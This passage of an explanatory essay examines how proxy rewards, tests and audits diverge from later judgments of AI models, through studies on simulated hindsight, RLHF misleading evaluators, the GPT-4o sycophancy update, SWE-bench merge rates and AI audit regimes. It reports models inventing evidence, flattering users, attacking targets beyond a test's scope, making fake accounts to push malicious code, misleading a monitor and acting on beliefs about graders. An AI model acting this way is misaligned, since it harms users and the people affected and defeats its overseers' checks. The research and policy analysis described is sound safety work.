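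The ideal remedy would be to wait until the customer has used the television, but that is slow and exposes people to real harm from bad advice. Liang and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate what happens after the customer decides. After seeing the simulated outcome, an evaluator picks the better of two conversations, and the assistant trains on these choices. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS).

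In each shopping task, the assistant had information on eight features of each of three products, and the customer required one of those features. The researchers scored real utility as −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. During training, the open model Llama-3.1-70B served as the customer, the evaluator and the simulator.

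After reinforcement learning on immediate feedback, an assistant based on Llama-2-7B received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 from simulated customers, on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' real utility averaged −0.71. At least 71 percent of them must therefore have bought something unsuitable. Average utility would have been higher if every customer had left without buying anything. With *partial hindsight*, in which the customer learns only whether the purchase meets the requirement, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18.

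The researchers then randomly assigned 200 participants to an assistant trained on immediate feedback or one trained on simulated hindsight, both based on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met their requirement and chose to keep or return it. Everyone, including those who hadn't bought anything, then gave a second rating.

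| Measure | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have found no meaningful difference between the assistants. The same people gave both ratings, so the drop from 3.74 to 2.65 comes from what they learned in between.

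The delay in this study was artificial, however. Half of the participants finished within five minutes, and nobody faced real consequences for choosing a bad television. Liang and colleagues published the work in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and the test settings were still a shop, restaurants and online courses.

### When the simulator is also a proxy

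Liang and colleagues argue that simulated hindsight reduces misalignment even when the simulator is inaccurate. The simulator can predict outcomes without seeing the conversation, so the assistant cannot use the conversation to bias the predictions in its favor. They conclude that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors.

This removes one way to exploit the reward, but an assistant can also be rewarded for errors it did not cause. Suppose two washing machines are really worth 0.6 and 0.2 to a customer. The simulator correctly predicts 0.6 for the first but predicts 0.8 for the second because it overestimates how long that machine will last. Training then rewards the assistant for recommending the second machine to everyone, which leaves each customer 0.4 worse off than the first machine would have. The assistant has said nothing false and has not influenced the simulator.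 This is the winner's curse again, with the simulator's forecast in place of the proxy's score.

The mathematical guarantee in *RLHS* does not cover such errors. It concerns how far ahead the evaluator can see. If each period counts γ times as much as the one before, and the reward per period varies by at most D, leaving out everything after N periods distorts a comparison by at most

γ^(N+1) × D / (1 − γ)

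With γ = 0.9 and D = 1, the limit is 3.1 after 10 periods and 0.05 after 50. Seeing more periods therefore brings the verdict closer to the one a person would give after seeing everything, provided the simulator predicts the events that would really happen. The formula does not account for errors in those predictions.

Liang and colleagues tested a less accurate simulator by replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model. In this shop, real utility after reinforcement learning was 0.12 with the smaller simulator, 0.18 with the larger one and −0.71 with immediate feedback.

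Shopping for a listed feature is an easy case because the relevant fact is already settled. When a customer asks for a television with 8K resolution, the simulator only has to tell the evaluator whether the television has it. Whether a piece of software will cause trouble in three years can't be looked up. A simulator would have to forecast that, and its mistakes may resemble the assistant's if the two learned from similar data.

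Partial hindsight also omits information, even when the simulation is accurate. In another example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said the $950 model was the only one that met the requirement. The customer bought it and found that the racks were adjustable, so the purchase looked good in hindsight. The researchers' measure scored it at 770/950 ≈ 0.81 instead of 1, but a customer who never hears about the cheaper model can't hold that against the assistant. The researchers also tried *oracle hindsight*, which reveals everything. It brought satisfaction and utility closer together, but real customers rarely get that much information.

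The agreement between simulated and real customers is encouraging but rests on only ten scenarios. In each one, Llama-3.1-70B preferred the same store as the majority of 30 people, but this result is still compatible with a true agreement rate of about 75 percent. Evaluators in RLHS also still see the conversation along with the outcome, so they may give the assistant some undeserved credit for a pleasant manner.

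### Too little time to check

People can also approve a bad answer because they lack the time to examine evidence they already have. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied this with two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer and ten to check a program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

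The reward during training came from proxies rather than human evaluators. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, and the other on people's verdicts on similar arguments. For the programs, the researchers first observed that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the reward was 1 for a program that passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

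Correctness barely changed, but human approval rose in all three runs. The last two columns show how often evaluators approved the model's answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Training run | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
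| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The question-answering model became better at defending wrong choices by inventing evidence and making its arguments more consistent. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the full tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the untrained model's. But the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's failed the first one.

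Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so carelessness does not explain the result. When the researchers trained models on correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to have come from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

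The evaluators were proxies for people with more time. Several readers without a time limit had established the right answers to the questions, and the programs came with an average of 34 tests each. Extra time would have helped the evaluators, but no amount of time studying the shopping assistant's conversation would have shown a customer that the television lacked 8K.

The models in the 2024 study are now small and old, but the pattern has appeared again with newer judges, including GPT-4.1 in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Liang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that language models exploit flawed rewards, and RLHS is an attempt to remove one such flaw. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. It could spot deliberately planted bad code almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on their trained model.

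### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered the difference between immediate and lasting approval in a widely used product. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

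The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding such behaviour in check. The company's automatic evaluations looked good, and the users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

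The users in the trial were real people judging the conversations they were having, but their feedback did not protect OpenAI here. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time (quoted in Willison, 2025).

This account fits the argument about foresight, but it is not an experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report measuring whether the users who liked the model were worse off weeks later. Part of the failure was unrelated to delay, since expert testers noticed something wrong before the release and OpenAI did not test for sycophancy in its launch checks.

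On April 27 OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its May account it said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned an optional early trial for some releases, where users could give direct feedback. These measures provide more kinds of evidence before a launch, but OpenAI still judges the model before most of the consequences appear.

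### Code that passes tests but not review

A software maintainer who reviews a change is partly predicting whether it will cause problems later. Researchers have compared such reviews directly with test results.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). It found that 38 percent of the attempts passed the tests written by the projects' developers. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the changes and judged none of them ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three lacked proper documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed. These are rough estimates from a very small sample, and METR's staff made them, not the projects' maintainers.

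In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three projects judged 296 pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes to a project) by five AI models. Nearly all had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change.

On average, the models' pass rate on the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share of changes the maintainers would merge. (METR counted changes that failed the tests as rejected. In a small check, maintainers would have accepted such a change on only 1 of 27 problems.)

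Part of this gap reflects how strict or inconsistent maintainers are. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. Dividing the models' merge rates by 0.68 shrinks the average gap to 24.2 percentage points. After this adjustment, maintainers would still reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests.

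The maintainers rejected changes for reasons ranging from poor style to code that broke other parts of the project or did not solve the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the maintainers' acceptance rate hardly changed. Many changes that would once have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on only three more problems than Opus 4 but wrote better code. The gap between passing the tests and being accepted can therefore widen or narrow from one model to the next, and METR found only weak evidence of a trend.

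The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because they had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after a first review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

Newer models have taken a harder test, but maintainers did not review their work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from the coding company Cognition, describes a benchmark built by more than 20 open-source developers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. The developers wrote the criteria a change must meet to be acceptable in their own projects, and programs and AI raters apply them. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and other changes earn a weighted share of the points.

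One task shows how such criteria can make an immediate verdict account for a later consequence. The task was to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The result on the screen is the same today, but if someone later changes where the function sends its warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. A maintainer foresaw this problem, which ordinary tests would have missed, and made it a reason for rejection.

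Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43 percent more essential criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra 42.8 percent, followed by Grok 4.7 with 28.6 percent. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 17.7 percent. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1 percent for Fable 5.2. These scores are not merge rates, because an acceptable change can earn less than full points. The share of acceptable changes is therefore at least as high as the score.

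Real maintainers have thus evaluated older models, but the results for current models come from a careful proxy for maintainers. If a developer trained a model on FrontierCode's criteria, the model's code could come to meet those criteria without satisfying the maintainers who wrote them.

Even a real decision to merge can turn out to be wrong. While preparing version 2.0, Cognition examined the solutions the projects had adopted and often found unhandled special cases. In 80 percent of tasks, its reference solution now differs from the project's own. One adopted solution, which the maintainers had judged on the evidence available at the time, contained a security hole that Cognition reported to them.

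### Surrogate outcomes

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. A drug trial that measures deaths can take years, so researchers often use a *surrogate*, an early measurement that stands in for the later outcome.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the classic warning that a treatment can improve a surrogate and worsen the outcome it stands for. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, and doctors prescribed them expecting to save lives. CAST admitted only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed in a preliminary phase, then randomly gave them that drug or a placebo. In results published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3 percent) had died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent).

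The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a criterion in 1989 for when a surrogate can replace the real outcome. A trial that finds no effect on the surrogate should imply that the treatment has no effect on the outcome, and vice versa. Besides a link between surrogate and outcome, this requires that

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

where Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome. Once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment must tell us nothing more about the outcome. In CAST, two patients with equally few extra beats would need the same risk of death whether or not they took the drug. They did not have it, probably because the drugs could themselves trigger fatal heart rhythms.

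In AI training, the policy takes the place of the treatment, the proxy judge's score (S) is the surrogate, and the final verdict (Y) is the outcome. A strong correlation between S and Y is not enough to satisfy the criterion. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, point to the *surrogate paradox*, in which a policy raises S, S correlates positively with Y, and the policy still lowers Y.

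For example, a shop might replace its assistant. S is 1 if a customer is satisfied after the conversation, and Y is 1 if the customer is still happy with the decision a month later.

| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied after the conversation | 50% | 90% |
| Of these, happy a month later | 80% | 50% |
| Of the others, happy a month later | 40% | 20% |
| All customers happy a month later | 60% | 47% |

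With either assistant, satisfied customers are much more likely to be happy later than dissatisfied ones. A developer using the old assistant's figures would predict that 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76 percent of the new assistant's customers will be happy later. The actual figure is 47 percent, because much of the increase in satisfaction comes from false claims the new assistant makes. Prentice's condition fails because a satisfied customer of the old assistant had an 80 percent chance of being happy later, while a satisfied customer of the new one has only a 50 percent chance.

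One way to improve the prediction is to add more early information. A *surrogate index*, which Landesberg and Narayan adapt from work by Athey and colleagues in economics, is the average outcome given the surrogate and other features X:

f(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

In the shop, X could record whether the assistant's claims match the catalogue. Suppose 80 percent of satisfied customers are happy later when the claims are true, and 20 percent when they are false. For the other customers, the figures are 40 and 0 percent. If the new assistant makes false claims to half of the customers in each group, the index predicts 0.45 × 80 + 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 40 + 0.05 × 0 = 47 percent, which is correct. To learn the figures for false claims, the developer needs later verdicts on some conversations that contain them, and the old assistant's records have none if it was always honest.

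### What optimization does to a surrogate

A surrogate index learned on one policy works for another if E[Y | S, X] is the same under both. Optimizing the policy on S can break this assumption, because training reinforces anything that raises the score, including response features that are missing from X and don't affect the final verdict.

The experiment by Egashira and colleagues with the word "python" is an extreme case. Most answers the checker accepted early on were right, so an index based on those verdicts would have predicted near-perfect accuracy for a model whose final accuracy was almost zero.

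Selecting answers by score does not have to break the assumption. Best-of-n chooses only by score, so it does not favor any answer over another with the same score on the same prompt. If X is the full prompt, E[Y | S, X] therefore stays the same. The final score may still fall, because very high-scoring answers can be worse than moderately high-scoring ones, but someone who knew the index for every score could predict the fall.

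Developers are rarely in that position. A small sample from the starting policy contains few answers with very high scores, so the index is least certain at the high scores that optimization moves toward. In practice, X also includes only a few features, such as response length, and omits some of what matters about a prompt. Training that adjusts shared parameters can also make some answers more common than others with the same score, as Li and colleagues saw with wrong answers that many questions had in common.

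For estimating a policy's average quality, a weaker condition is enough. Landesberg and Narayan require only that the index's errors average zero under the new policy:

E_π[Y − f(S, X)] = 0

A developer can check this with fresh final verdicts on the new policy's responses, but has to wait for them.

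## Internal audits in place of regulators and outside testers

Sometimes the final judge is an institution, such as a regulator, that may rule on an AI model months after its release or only after an accident. The developer therefore has to decide before release whether the model is safe enough.

Here, *internal audit* means a company's assessment of its own model's safety or legal compliance. The term has a narrower meaning in corporate governance. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) describes a unit that examines how well a company manages its risks and reports directly to the board, which gives it some independence from the managers it examines. In an *outside evaluation*, people who don't work for the developer test the model, usually with the developer's permission. A *regulator's decision* has legal force and can result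 in a fine or an order to withdraw the product.

The company's own staff can see the most. They can examine training data, unreleased versions and records of everything the model did in training. Outside evaluators often get only the model itself for a limited time, although they can compare models from competing companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that access to confidential information usually depends on individually negotiated contracts, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A regulator may see little before a release, but it can learn about accidents and complaints afterwards and may have the power to demand documents.

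A government body can test a model without having the power to regulate it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, and describes the test in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The model attacked targets outside its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. AISI could report this but had no legal power to stop the release.

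### Measuring, choosing and training

A company that uses its audit only to measure a finished model has not trained the model to pass, but it can still fit the audit to the model by choosing what to test, when to stop testing and which results to publish. The model may also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested.

An audit needs to be more accurate when a company uses it to choose between versions. Because of the winner's curse, the best result probably overstates how good that version is. If the audit is too noisy to tell the versions apart, the company will choose on other grounds.

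Training is the greatest threat to an audit's reliability, because the model can learn to pass the audit even if no one uses its score as a reward. Suppose a model has 100 faults, and the audit's scenarios can reveal 40 of them. The developer trains the model until 35 of the 40 are gone, then repeats the audit. It now reveals 5 faults, 88 percent fewer than before. If the repairs did not carry over to the faults the audit missed, the model still has 65. The developer was right to make the repairs, but the repeated audit no longer indicates how many faults remain.

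Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, lists "contamination or 'Goodharting'" among the risks it examines. It also describes automatic monitoring of the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning. Anthropic used the same monitoring tools to filter examples for another stage of training, so the tools helped shape the model as well as check it.

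The clearest account of choosing between versions of a model concerns Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic trained two versions. The first trained on early forms of a few *alignment environments*, which are tasks meant to teach a model to respect limits. In one kind of environment, the task was impossible, and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The second version trained without these environments and with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions.

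The version without the tasks did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment evaluations, but the difference was no larger than past variation between training runs, and the version scored about as well as Mythos Preview. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it as Mythos 5. The company now believes removing the alignment environments was a mistake caused by imperfect information. The internal audit had correctly found this version to be worse, but the difference was too small to outweigh the employees' preference.

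Anthropic has since added a test with an impossible hacking task to its audits and is expanding its training on impossible tasks. This training may teach the model to stop whenever it reaches a limit, or only when a task resembles the ones it practised on. A test built on the same idea may not show which the model learned, so an outside tester with different scenarios would be useful.

There is little direct evidence on training against compliance audits. Training on tasks that resemble an audit differs from training on the audit itself, and researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which they trained a model to pass an internal compliance audit and then asked a regulator to judge it.

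### The test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 AISI tested Mythos 5 on hacking exercises in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

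In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

The test's instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route, so the exercise was very difficult or even impossible to solve within the rules (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). AISI had set out to measure hacking ability and learned about the model's willingness to break rules partly by accident.

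Anthropic had found related behaviour in earlier assessments. Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials through low-level access to a computer's processes, and Claude Fable 5 had justified price-fixing in a business simulation after calling it unethical. But in a September 2026 assessment of four other incidents, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". In one of those incidents, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real.

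A missing scenario is enough to explain why Anthropic's audit gave no warning, so this does not show that the model had learned to pass the audit. It is also unclear whether the other version of Mythos 5 would have behaved better in AISI's test. In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with more alignment environments. An AI rater scored both models for biased reasoning in simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

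Anthropic's records also contained evidence that it initially missed. All four incidents in the September assessment happened during the company's regular pre-release evaluations. It found three by scanning about 141,000 records in July, but this search missed some records with internet access. The fourth came to light in August, when staff were gathering records for METR, and Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records.

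Anthropic's first interpretation was also too generous. In July it described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the internet they were using was simulated. After closer study, it concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the internet was real. An internal monitoring system, itself an AI rater, made a similar mistake. When Anthropic tested it on the Mythos 5 record, it flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning had led it to treat the rest as harmless. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

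### What the two investigations found

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the AISI incident on October 23. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's experiments. The researchers took the progress summary the model would have worked from just before it submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real. The model then continued the task with a simulated internet.

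Mythos 5 still attacked in all 25 runs with 16 additions. But when the researchers asked it directly after about four additions, it said more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An auditor who only asked the model whether such an attack was acceptable would have learned little about what it would do.

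Both organizations also built simulated hacking exercises to compare models. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting malicious code. The AISI figures below include only runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (AISI) |
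|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The definitions and scenarios differ, so the columns do not show which organization was stricter. But Anthropic reported higher, and therefore worse, figures for its own models than the outside tester did. Both sets of tests put Mythos 5 far above the other models.

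The two organizations have different evidence about why the newer models do better. Anthropic suspects that better training helped, and it could test this by training two copies of a model differently. Järviniemi and colleagues had no detailed information about the training. They found that the newer Claude models more often suspected they were in an alignment test, so they could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. They could, however, run the same scenarios on OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32 percent of runs, although it usually stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated.

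These judgments were not fully independent. AISI and Anthropic discussed their findings with each other during the investigation. AISI ran its simulations with a version of Petri, an auditing tool Anthropic had released, and used Claude Opus 5 to conduct the tests and classify the results. If Opus 5 misses certain problems, both Anthropic and AISI could miss them too. AISI is giving METR access to the records for a separate review.

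### Auditors who depend on the company

An auditor from outside the company may still have reasons to please it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in Gujarat, India, and published the results in 2013. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the customer.

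The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group continued to hire their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers changed the system in several ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning, a procedure called *back-checking*.
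- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but back-checks showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit.

Auditors in the reformed system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so incompetence cannot explain the false reports. Pollution at plants in the reformed system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the worst polluters cut their emissions.

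The experiment tested the reforms largely as a package, so it does not show, for example, how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks. An AI audit is also less clear-cut than a smokestack measurement, which another engineer can repeat. But the study shows that an outside auditor can be a poor proxy for the regulator when the company chooses and pays the auditor, and that changing those incentives can improve the product as well as the report.

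Car emissions tests show how a company can fit its product to an audit without falsifying any measurements. For many years, European authorities approved new cars based on a standard laboratory test on rollers. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, found that in 2001 cars emitted about 9 percent more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test. By 2015 the difference had grown to about 42 percent.

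Manufacturers had learned to exploit permitted tolerances, for instance in how they prepared the test cars, and had adopted technologies that saved more fuel in the laboratory than on the road. Cars did become more efficient, but much of the official improvement did not occur in real driving.

Volkswagen installed software that detected the laboratory test and reduced nitrogen oxide emissions only during the test. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported road measurements of three diesel cars, taken with portable instruments. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, exceeded the US limit, one of them by a factor of 15 to 35. The company admitted the deception in 2015. The European Union introduced road tests for new models in 2017, which made it harder for cars to pass by performing well only in the laboratory.

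### An audit law with little enforcement

Since 2023, New York City has required yearly independent bias audits of certain automated tools that employers use to screen applicants or employees. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify the people the tools assess.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reported that student investigators had checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing report is a violation or the law doesn't cover the employer's tool.

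The New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement of the law in December 2025. The responsible city department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Applicants may not know that software assessed them, and the city's telephone service misdirected 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls about such tools. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

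Those 17 cases are not proven violations and would need further investigation. But the difference shows that an absence of penalties may be weak evidence of compliance. A company that trained or selected its hiring software to avoid complaints to the city would have had almost no data to learn from.

### Access and independence

Internal auditors can inspect a model before anyone else has it, ask the engineers who trained it, and test a repair the same day, advantages that outsiders would find hard to match. Speed matters because audits go out of date. Gomez and colleagues cite an average of about 110 days between major releases, and judge that findings about a model's behaviour lose value faster than findings about security systems or management. Giving outsiders wider access also increases the risk that someone will steal confidential information or the model itself.

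Despite these advantages, internal audits involve a conflict of interest, because the people who delay a release may also be held responsible for the delay. Readers outside the company often depend on its description of what it checked. Three days after publishing the Mythos Preview risk report, Anthropic clarified that it had tested only one key component of its training monitor, not the full system, against deliberate attempts at evasion. Outside readers would have had little chance of noticing that the test was limited in this way.

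Gomez and colleagues favour combining an internal chief auditor with outside specialists as a flexible option. The auditor would report to the board, and the specialists would see only as much sensitive information as they needed. This arrangement would probably make it harder for managers to suppress bad news, but the company would still choose the specialists.

Brundage and colleagues propose audits by independent organizations with secure access to confidential information. They describe four levels of assurance, the lowest of which they regard as the best of current practice. At that level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, but the methods for the top two levels do not exist yet.

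Their proposals address several of the weaknesses seen in Gujarat. Auditors would disclose financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. They would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

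Independent auditors can also make mistakes, as AISI's faulty instructions show. The company could sensibly run frequent audits and fix what it finds, while outsiders keep some scenarios secret and repeat a random sample of the company's tests. Developers could still learn from the outside results over several releases, so the outsiders would need to replace their scenarios regularly.

### Who judges last in the EU and California

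Outside testing of general-purpose AI models is still largely voluntary in Britain. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without first submitting it to AISI. AISI included the model in its October study, but customers already had it.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The developer makes the first judgment and does not need the European Commission's approval before release. But since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

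A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Developers who sign it agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find suitable evaluators. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code also requires companies to make their board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance that risk management is adequate. Companies can choose whether their own staff or outsiders provide that assurance.

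The Act relies even more on internal assessment for many specialized systems. Software that screens job applicants counts as high-risk, but its provider can carry out the required conformity assessment without an outside body. Authorities can still investigate afterwards.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to involve any. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The company may therefore be the only judge before a release, since the state usually steps in only once there is an incident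 to investigate or a published statement to challenge.

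## Models that act on beliefs about who is grading

An internal audit and an outside test can agree about a model and still mislead us about how it behaves when nobody is testing it. Agreement during training has the same limit. Suppose a test suite and a maintainer agree on every change a coding model writes in training, so the gap between their verdicts is zero. The model may have learned to write code the maintainer can use, or to work out what its grader checks and supply that. Both policies get the same rewards on these tasks, so GRPO does not select between them, but they may behave differently when the model expects a different grader or none.

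*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* points out that a penalty for lying looks the same in a training record as a penalty for getting caught lying. The essay predicts that models will learn to avoid getting caught, because graders miss the sneakiest misbehaviour and so end up rewarding it. If the grader caught every lie, the rewards would not favour learning to avoid getting caught over learning not to lie.

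### Reward-seeking, exploits and talk about graders

A model is *reward-seeking* to the extent that it chooses its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a program that scores a test, or a monitor that watches the model after release. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) change a model's belief about what its grader rewards and test whether its behaviour changes. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization.

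Exploiting a scoring error is different from seeking reward. The models that learned to write "python" in the experiment by Egashira and colleagues earned undeserved rewards, but they could have done so out of habit, without any notion of a checker. A model acting out of habit would keep writing the word after learning that the checker had changed, while a reward-seeker would stop. A reward-seeker can also behave well all the time, as long as it believes that its grader rewards honest work.

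In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI uses *metagaming* to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. A model can speculate about a hidden grader and still do what the user asked. It can also act on a belief about the grader without writing anything down. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of runs but took actions aimed at a grader in 39 to 42 percent.

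*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes the most blatant case. When a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

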